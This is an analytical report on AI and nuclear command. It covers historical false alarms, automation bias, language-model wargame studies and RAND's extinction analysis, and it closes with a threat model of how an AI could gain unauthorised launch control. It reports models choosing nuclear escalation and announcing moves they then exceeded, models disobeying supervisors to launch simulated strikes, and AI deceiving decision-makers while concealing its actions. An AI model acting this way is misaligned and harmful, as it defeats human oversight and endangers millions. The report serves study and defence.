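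Better AI could also make other countries' weapons more vulnerable to attack. If software could reliably find submarines at sea or missile launchers on the road, a state that depended on them for retaliation might fear losing them in a first strike. Shanahan thinks this would increase the pressure to strike first, especially if the state with the software had also automated parts of its own launch process. In that case, an AI system could make nuclear war more likely even if it worked as intended and had no role in launching weapons.

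## Can people be relied on to catch a machine's false warning?

AI is entering nuclear command through the tools that collect and interpret information, so the main safeguard against de facto AI control is a person who notices when the information is wrong. So far, people have recognised every publicly known false warning of a nuclear attack before anyone launched a weapon. In nearly every case, though, they could check the warning against a source the fault had not affected, such as a second sensor. If an AI system merged all the sensor data into one picture, people could still review its warnings but might have no independent source to check them against.

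### The simulated attack of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared in the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and silo missiles. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board.

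NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, as a distortion.

The false picture was convincing because its designers had meant it to look like an attack. But the simulation had entered the system downstream of the sensors, so their readings were still correct. Radar sites told the warning centre they saw no attack, and after six minutes the satellites had not confirmed one either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that tension with Moscow was low, so there was some scepticism from the beginning.

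One alarm from this period came within a minute of reaching the president. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke at three in the morning to a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and asked for confirmation. A second call put the number at 2,200. He was about to telephone President Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

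### The 46-cent chip

NORAD sent the other command centres a continuous message giving the number of missiles it had detected. The number was normally zero, and the stream of zeros showed that the line was working. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the first serious alarm from declassified documents. At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD then reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews shut the engines down. At 2.31 the same display showed 2,020 ICBMs. The Pentagon's display began to show missiles at 2.37, including 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

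By about 2.40 every command post believed the data were wrong, according to a Senate report. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a more senior conference at 2.49, and two minutes later the Pacific airborne command post took off. The alert ended 33 minutes after it began. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the fault recurred. Strategic Air Command started the bombers' engines a second time and kept its alert in force for 13 minutes after the other centres had closed their conference.

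Officers could tell these alarms were false because they had more than one source of data. Strategic Air Command received some satellite and radar data directly, alongside the numbers from NORAD, and the direct data showed no attack. The false numbers also kept changing and differed between centres. An AI program that combined the data into one consistent picture might remove these clues.

Podvig is more troubled by what people did after they stopped believing the display. Their checklists had steps for responding to a threat but no option for distrusting the machine, so they kept following the steps. He asks readers to imagine an assessment from a sophisticated AI system in place of the display. Officers could still have called NORAD, but that would not have helped if NORAD did not know how the system reached its conclusion.

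### What Petrov knew

Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite-warning centre in September 1983 when its computer reported five missiles coming from the United States. The computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, and Petrov telephoned his superiors to insist that it was false. Popular accounts say instead that he held back the alarm and saved the world, but several levels of command stood above him, and specialists disagree about whether Soviet leaders would have launched before a nuclear weapon had exploded on their territory. Petrov could not be sure he was right, and he did not know what would happen if he kept quiet.

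He had reasons for his guess. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, so five made little sense, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. He also knew the software unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning the warning system, which had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

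A successor would have only some of this knowledge. Engineers could easily write a rule that five missiles are too few for a real attack, but that rule is less safe than it was in 1983, because North Korea might attack with a handful of missiles and a strike on a country's leaders would not need hundreds. Radar data would still help if it reached the officer separately. Petrov's knowledge of the software would be hardest to replace, because an officer today is more likely to use a program that a contractor built. If that program is a learned model, even the contractor may not know which unusual inputs will trigger a false warning, as sunlight on clouds did in the Soviet system.

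### The Norwegian rocket

The alarm of 25 January 1995 was different because Russian radar had correctly detected a rocket rising from Norway. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but it was larger than their earlier rockets and its path at first resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. The warning reached President Yeltsin, and aides activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a launch. After several minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

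Accounts differ on how seriously the Russian leadership took the threat. A second sensor would not have settled whether the rocket was a threat, since it would have detected the same rocket. The crew needed a document that was in another government office, and without it they could only wait and watch where the rocket went.

### How much the record proves

After the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but argued that "human safeguards" left no chance of irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, thought this too optimistic. He argued that if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis, officers might have been more nervous and sent the bombers into the air.

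Good evidence supports Brown. In 1979 and 1980, American centres held between 1,500 and 2,000 routine conferences a year about possible missile launches, and judged fewer than 100 a year to be potential threats to North America, so people were regularly sorting ordinary launches from dangerous ones. But serious false alarms are rare, and the record has only five, counting the two in June 1980 separately, none of which led to disaster. If people failed to catch 45 per cent of such alarms, they would still catch five in a row about one time in twenty. The real failure rate is surely much lower, because many officers examined each alarm, but we cannot tell how low from the record alone.

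### The Chinese ship

The false report in spring 2026 that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme did not involve a sensor. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how a special operations analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. That format apparently made it look like any other report, and the military prepared to board the ship.

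Officials caught the error just before the operation, when they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They learned only then that the analyst had used AI, according to the passages from CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). CNN has not established what the ship was carrying. The reason the officials looked again is not public, and it could have been a routine check or one person's suspicion.

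CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since boarding a ship need not lead to fighting. Three Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), but even their letter referred only to a "potential" AI hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact.

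If the account is right, this is de facto control on a small scale, because a chatbot supplied the reason for the operation, apparently without the commanders knowing. The error was also harder to see than the ones in 1980, because a well-written report in the usual format gives the reader no reason for suspicion, unlike a display that jumps from 2 missiles to 200. The officials had time to go back to the original intelligence, but officers assessing a missile warning might not have that time.

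### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades. The largest experiment on it in national security is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn varied how much testing and training the adviser was said to have had, and studied how far respondents relied on the advice.

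People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

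A short training course on a new AI tool could therefore move an officer from healthy suspicion into the group that trusts it too much. The course would have to cover how the tool fails as well as how to use it.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for military personnel, because the staff who identify aircraft are fairly junior and there is no reason to expect them to behave differently from the public. That is plausible for the basic tendency, but survey respondents have no training in the task, no colleagues to consult and no consequences to face if they are wrong. There appears to be no published experiment on nuclear warning crews, so the closest evidence comes from other professions.

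Expertise makes radiologists and pilots less likely to accept a machine's error, but it doesn't fully protect them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the AI rating was correct, but only about 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80 to 20 per cent. In a flight simulator, Mosier and colleagues (1998) showed airline pilots a false engine-fire message that other instruments contradicted. Most shut down the engine, and many later remembered signs of fire that had not been there.

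Language models may make the problem worse. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school, which found that people using these models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

Nuclear warning crews differ from these groups in ways that could make them better or worse at catching errors. They work in teams, can phone other centres and have procedures for confirming an attack, so they should catch more errors than a radiologist working alone. But a radiologist can learn from later tests whether a diagnosis was right, whereas no warning officer has ever seen a real nuclear attack on a screen. The size of the effect among crews is unknown, but it would be unwise to assume that it is close to zero.

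### What an alarm is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why independent sensors matter so much. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 peaceful day in 1,000. Even with a sensor this accurate, any given alarm is almost certainly false.

Over 100 million days, there would be a real attack on 1,000 days on average, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms on the other 99,999,000 days. Of the roughly 101,000 alarms, 990 would be real, or about 1 per cent.

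If we add a second sensor that is just as good and fails independently, both will detect a real attack 0.99 × 0.99 = 98 per cent of the time, which gives 980 real alarms. Both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million days, which gives 100 false alarms. When both sensors raise an alarm, it is therefore real about 91 per cent of the time.

Finally, suppose the data from both sensors pass through one AI model, and on 1 day in 10,000 the model makes an error that makes both sensors appear to show an attack. That adds about 10,000 false alarms to the existing 100.

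| Arrangement | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 100,000 | 990 ÷ 100,990 ≈ 1% |
| Two independent sensors agree | 980 | 100 | 980 ÷ 1,080 ≈ 91% |
| Two sensors agree, through one model | 980 | 10,100 | 980 ÷ 11,080 ≈ 9% |

The model in this example is ten times less likely to give a false alarm than either sensor, yet it removes most of the benefit of having two sensors. This is a common-mode failure, and adding more sensors would not fix it. Even with perfect sensors, there would be 1,000 real alarms and 10,000 false ones from the model, so still only 9 per cent of alarms would be real. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the model could make such an error only about once in 300 years, a rate too low for engineers to establish by watching the system work.

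An officer looking at the screen could not tell the case in the second row of the table from the case in the third, because two sensors seem to agree in both. To judge how strong this evidence is, the officer has to know whether both sensors' data passed through the same software.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the daily chance of an attack. If a crisis raised that daily chance to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from a single sensor would be real about half the time. Officers are therefore right to consider the political situation, as they did in 1979. But doing so also makes a false alarm more believable in a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

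### Could AI catch people's mistakes?

People make plenty of mistakes without AI, as when somebody in Moscow failed to pass on Norway's notice in 1995. Keating quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford, as saying that there were always bad intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

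The strike on the school in Minab shows how hard it can be to separate human error from machine error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. The senators' letter cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated map data. Both accounts could be true if people failed to update the data and the software passed the error along. Keating reports that Palantir, which makes the targeting system, later upgraded it to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

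Software could do something similar for nuclear warning. A simple program could have flagged the 1980 alarm, because the missile count jumped from 2 to 200 while the sensors detected nothing. In 1995, a program that matched radar tracks against launch notices might have identified the rocket at once, if someone had given it the notice. Agahi cautions that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, because that judgment depends on political and military context that AI may lack.

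Suppose a second AI system in the invented example checks every alarm, rejecting 90 per cent of the false ones and wrongly rejecting 1 per cent of the real ones. About 970 real alarms and 1,010 false ones would remain, raising the share that are real from 9 to 49 per cent. This supports using AI as a checker, provided that the second system does not make the same errors as the first.

By the same arithmetic, an officer who rejects most false alarms adds as much protection as a good independent program, while one who approves everything adds none. The best arrangement would probably use both an officer and checking software, with the software able only to flag a warning as doubtful. The software's worst mistake would then be to delay the response to a real attack, which matters less to a country with submarines at sea.

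### When a human veto is real

People have a real veto only if they have enough time to check a warning, information that did not come through the same machine, the authority to refuse, and practice in refusing. The false alarms show why each condition matters.

Time is the scarcest resource for people checking a warning. In 1979 it took six minutes to establish that the satellites had not confirmed an attack, but American officers now have only three minutes for their first assessment. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. Governments would have to trace that influence beforehand so that officers know which of their sources rely on the same AI model.

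Procedures can require officers to check a warning against independent information. NORAD talking points from 1980, published by the National Security Archive, indicate that Strategic Air Command would no longer raise its alert on the basis of the display alone. It would wait for NORAD to state its confidence in the warning or for data directly from the sensors. A similar rule for AI would forbid officers to act on a model's assessment until they had seen supporting data that had not passed through the model.

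Officers with authority to refuse must be able to say that they do not trust the machine and stop there, an option that Podvig found missing from the officers' checklists in 1980. They should not have to prove that the machine is broken. It should be enough to report that nobody can confirm the warning. Engineers took days to trace the fault in 1980 and never fully explained the one in 1979, so an officer with three minutes cannot expect to find the cause.

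Crews would need to practise refusing because it goes against most military training, which rewards people for carrying out procedures quickly and correctly. In some exercises the AI should be wrong, so that crews have to reject its output. Commanders could then measure how well the human safeguard works by counting how many of the planted errors crews caught. Crews would need more of these exercises as the AI improved, because they would see fewer real errors day to day. The exercises would also have to run on equipment with no connection to the live displays, since the 1979 false alarm began as a test.

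## What do AI models do in simulated nuclear crises?

An AI system could also influence a nuclear decision by recommending how to respond to a crisis. To find out what language models might recommend, researchers put them in simulated crises. A model plays a national leader or adviser, reads a description of the situation and chooses from a list of actions, usually ranging from diplomacy to nuclear war. In longer games, a program works out the consequences and the model chooses again. Researchers then count how often the model escalates, meaning that it moves to more hostile or violent actions. Models have often chosen to use nuclear weapons in these games, but the same model can go from almost never using them to using them every time, depending on the rules.

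*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) did much to start this work, though the models it tested are now old. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days and chose among 27 actions. Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated early in the game. Nuclear strikes made up about 7 per cent of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its stated reason for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." The share was at most about 0.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while the standard GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons.

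### A tournament between three models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games between more recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself. The models led two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear warheads and the other a larger army.

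In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions. Payne placed these on a scale that the models could not see. Complete surrender was −95, a return to the starting positions was 0, all-out conventional war was 100 and a limited nuclear strike was 450. A threat to destroy cities was 850, and an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres was 1,000.

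The side that acted at the higher level gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Payne also built in accidents, so a move at the nuclear levels had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going one to three steps further than the model had chosen. Only the model that made the move was told it was an accident.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. The exception was GPT-5.2's 40-turn game against itself, in which neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

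| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games reaching tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games reaching strategic threats (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games reaching strategic nuclear war (1,000) | None | One, by choice | Two, both by accident |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

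The first row probably overstates deliberate nuclear use. It counts every game in which a model reached 450 or more, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats, so a model could be counted without firing anything. The counts also include accidents, at least at the top of the scale. An accident occurred at some point in 86 per cent of the games.

None of the models ever made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions. The mildest action they chose, in about 7 per cent of moves, was to return to the starting positions. Nuclear strikes rarely made an opponent back down. After a move at 450 or above, the other side de-escalated 18 per cent of the time according to Payne's text, or 14 per cent according to one of his tables.

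### Bluffs and deadlines

GPT-5.2 did roughly what it had announced 75 per cent of the time, Claude 72 per cent and Gemini 50 per cent. At low levels of escalation Claude did so 84 per cent of the time, but between 200 and 500 on the scale it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while little was at stake and exploiting it later.

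The set-up encouraged some of this behaviour. The models were asked for an announcement and an action separately, which suggests that the two might differ, and one of the two leaders is described in his profile as unpredictable and cunning. When Gemini wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool", it may have been acting out the role it was given. Payne replies that each model showed the same tendencies whichever country it led, which is good evidence that the profiles do not explain everything.

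Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It played six of the nine games whose scenario had no deadline. Its median highest level in these was 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it reached 450 in only one. The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won by the deadline, victory went to whoever held more territory, though half of these games ended well before then. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in all eight of its games with a deadline, and its median highest level rose to 900. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It made a limited nuclear strike and won.

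In another game, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. GPT-5.2's other strategic nuclear war also began when an accident turned a lesser move, a final warning, into an attack.

GPT-5.2's opponents did not predict the change. Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of a 12-turn game and predicted at most a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through just before losing to it. The models' forecasts were fairly accurate on most turns but failed on some of the turns that decided the game, which is a problem for the Heritage Foundation's idea that AI could predict how an enemy will react to a strike.

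Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 showed restraint because human raters rewarded cautious answers during its training, and that enough pressure can overcome this restraint. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The two groups of games also differed in more than the deadline. In two of the four scenarios with deadlines, the models were told that they faced national destruction or the overthrow of their government, and in one they were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of that scenario without an enforced deadline, but his description of the 21 games does not include those rounds. The deadline probably mattered, but it is unclear how much.

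### How much the rules explain

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. A player gained territory by choosing a higher level of escalation than its opponent, so a player that made a concession lost territory and got nothing in return. A threat against cities counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. The scoring did not penalise civilian deaths. A strategic nuclear attack ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn, so a model could destroy its opponent's cities and win.

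Nuclear escalation was often a sensible way to play under these rules, so a model may have chosen it simply because it suited the game. The high overall rates are therefore weak evidence of what the models would recommend in a real crisis. The differences between models are more informative because all three played by the same rules, though each played only 14 games.

Small changes to the instructions can also have large effects. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran a version of Rivera and colleagues' game using a small model, Mistral 7B. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, telling the model to think about de-escalation before it acted. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and nuclear strikes disappeared. Reducing the randomness of the model's output cut the score by 48 per cent.

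Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Although they tested only one small model, with ten runs of each version, their result shows that users have some control over escalation. But if 50 words can make a model calmer, different wording could presumably make it more aggressive, even if the writer doesn't intend that.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that even the language of the prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear launch. Nine models each advised a country on the last move of a board game. Their country was the only one with nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. In one scenario, the country was already winning, so a launch was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended one in 12 of 30 runs in English,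 but in none of 30 runs in Japanese.

Touchent then told the model which language to write all its analysis in. Given an English prompt, it launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The first result is perhaps more worrying, because the model launched 40 per cent of the time when given the English prompt without that instruction. A staff officer could easily add an instruction to reason in English without expecting it to affect the advice.

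### Advice on single questions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, asks models for advice on one decision at a time. The think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI published it in August. Of its 151 scenarios, 76 are about escalation in a crisis. Another 25 each cover arms control, proliferation (whether a country should seek nuclear weapons) and non-proliferation (how strongly it should act against another country's nuclear programme). The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advises and adding sentences that raise the pressure. They put each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

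The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and four Chinese models: DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3. In the escalation scenarios, they could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. ERNIE chose a nuclear option in 8 per cent of its answers and GLM in 23 per cent, and the other models fell in between. Nearly all of these nuclear choices were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

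A model that is cautious in a crisis may not be cautious on other questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in escalation but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Gemini recommended no escalation most often (58 per cent of the time), but it also chose nuclear use most often and rejected arms control in 69 per cent of its answers. GLM rejected arms control in 72 per cent, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated in more than half. On proliferation, every model advised against seeking nuclear weapons at least 99 per cent of the time.

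The arms control figures partly reflect the lack of an option to cooperate with conditions. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions, as real negotiators usually would.

The country a model was advising affected its choices more than the added pressure did. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries do have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited them. But planners who used such a model to play North Korea would see an enemy about three times as likely to choose a nuclear option as the United States in the same situation. If the model exaggerated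 that difference, it could encourage the planners to strike first.

Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no statistically significant change.

The models also gave inconsistent answers when only the order of the options changed. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

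### One model in three settings

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to compare the settings.

| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: advice on a single decision | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne: long game, no deadline | Reached 450 or above in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne: game with a deadline | Reached 450 or above in 8 of 8 games |
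| Touchent: last move, no possible retaliation, prompt in English | Launched in 100% of runs |

Payne counts games, while the others count single answers, and a low rate per decision can add up over a game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If two players each had an independent 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, the chance of at least one use over 16 turns would be 1 − 0.98³² = 48 per cent. So the benchmark's low figure and a fairly high rate of nuclear use in a long crisis could both be true.

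But this arithmetic cannot explain the last row, where GPT-5.2 made only one decision and the rules guaranteed victory with no downside. No row of the table measures GPT-5.2's general willingness to use nuclear weapons.

### Comparison with human experts

None of these three studies had people play the same game, so they cannot show that the models are more willing than humans to use nuclear weapons. Payne compares his results with the record since 1945, in which no leader has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers. But those leaders faced real consequences, so people playing his game would be a fairer comparison.

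*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with AI models in a simulated crisis, but the models were older and the game had no nuclear option. The 214 experts played in 48 teams. In the game, American and Chinese vessels confront each other near the Taiwan Strait, and an American AI weapon then misfires and kills members of China's maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams of experts facing the same choices.

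The models and the human experts chose many of the same actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were no closer to the experts by this measure. Some of the differences were dangerous. The president's instructions put protecting American lives first and also asked the players to avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese vessels more often with these instructions than without them.

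The models were also poor at imitating disagreement. Lamparth and colleagues described some simulated teams as strict pacifists and others as aggressive sociopaths, but this did not significantly change what the teams did. Team members rarely argued, even when the prompt told them to. This is a serious weakness in a group of advisers, because one reason to consult several people is that somebody may object.

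### From a simulation to real advice

A model may behave differently if it recognises that a crisis is simulated. Touchent's prompt called the exercise an academic simulation, partly because some models refuse to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences. Neither study tested whether the models believed what they were told. Recognising the simulation could distort the results in either direction. A model might launch freely because nobody can get hurt, or hold back because it suspects that someone is checking its behaviour.

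The newest models in these studies are Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. The existing results are a poor guide to how these would behave, because even closely related models can differ. When neither side was ahead in Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. But when a launch was the only way to win, Opus launched in 90 per cent.

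A model that can act would be more dangerous than one that only advises. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, in which some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. A model that only advises cannot launch a strike, but its leanings still matter if officials tend to accept its advice. A model that readily suggests nuclear threats could make them seem like a normal option. One that trusts opponents too much could mislead a president. GPT-5.2 might have done so in Payne's games without deadlines, where it kept expecting its opponents to show more restraint than they did.

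An officer who asks a model once sees one confident recommendation and cannot tell whether a second run would produce a different one. Staff could ask the same question several times, changing the order of the options each time, and report how much the answers varied. This would expose unstable advice, but consistent answers would not prove that the advice was good. In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

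## Could an AI gain launch control that nobody gave it?

In the simulated crises, researchers gave the models the power to launch. There is no public evidence that any AI has come close to gaining that power without authorisation. Judging the danger therefore means working out what an AI would need to do this, and how well existing safeguards would stop it.

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether an AI could kill every human being. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer says the team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate, and asked only whether an AI could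 succeed with each, not whether it would try.

They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, there are too many people, spread too widely, for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. They found the other two threats more serious. They could not rule out extinction by disease, and found that a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

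According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems such as those that launch nuclear weapons, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. He thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), also described three ways AI might lead to nuclear use. A government might deliberately bring AI into its nuclear decisions. An AI might deceive the people making those decisions, either with "soft" disinformation about an adversary's intentions or with "hard" disinformation, meaning manipulated technical data or signals. Or an AI might gain unauthorised control, most likely through computer networks at a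 future time when safeguards were weak.

An AI would need only one of the three to start a nuclear war. If it deceived a president into ordering a strike, for example, it would not also need to break into the launch system. The Sociable concluded that an AI would need all three, which understates the danger.

### Why nuclear use is a lower bar

RAND concluded that AI had no plausible way to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. That conclusion depends on how many people would survive a nuclear war, so it does not rule out an AI starting one. Vermeer himself says that such a war would be cataclysmic.

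An AI would also need less to cause a launch than to cause extinction. It would not have to keep running afterwards or aim to kill everyone. Vermeer writes that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but a nuclear launch could, as the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest.

Critics of the study argue that extinction is the wrong test even for people worried about an AI takeover, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that could credibly threaten a few cities might gain control in the same way, and could then pursue any other aims without hurry. The critics also object that the researchers could examine only methods that people had already thought of, while a far more intelligent system might find others.

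The study's defenders answer that RAND deliberately chose a narrow question and never meant to reassure anyone about nuclear war. They add that even a very intelligent AI would have a limited set of physical tools, so critics ought to name a method the researchers missed. The defenders are right about the study's purpose, but the critics' point about threats matters here, because an AI that could launch nuclear weapons might gain a great deal without launching any. Rotterdam is an imperfect comparison, though. The German army had already invaded and could occupy the country, whereas an AI would have to find people or machines to enforce its demands.

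### Four conditions for unauthorised control

To cause a launch that no government had authorised it to cause, an AI system would need:

1. a motive, or a faulty objective that led to the same result;
2. a path into the relevant systems;
3. valid codes, or some way to make the crews act;
4. concealment for long enough to finish.

Each condition has barriers in its way. Some are physical, some depend on people and some are software.

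| Condition | Physical barriers | Human barriers | Software barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive or faulty objective | None | Developers who test a model and can withdraw it | Training, and limits on what the model can do |
| Path into the systems | Networks with no outside connection; old analogue equipment | Staff who decide what to connect | Encryption and access controls |
| Codes, or crews who act | Safes, launch keys and locks on the weapons | Rules that require several people to act | Codes that authenticate an order |
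| Concealment | Separate lines to the sensor sites | Officers who compare sources | Programs that monitor networks and AI models |

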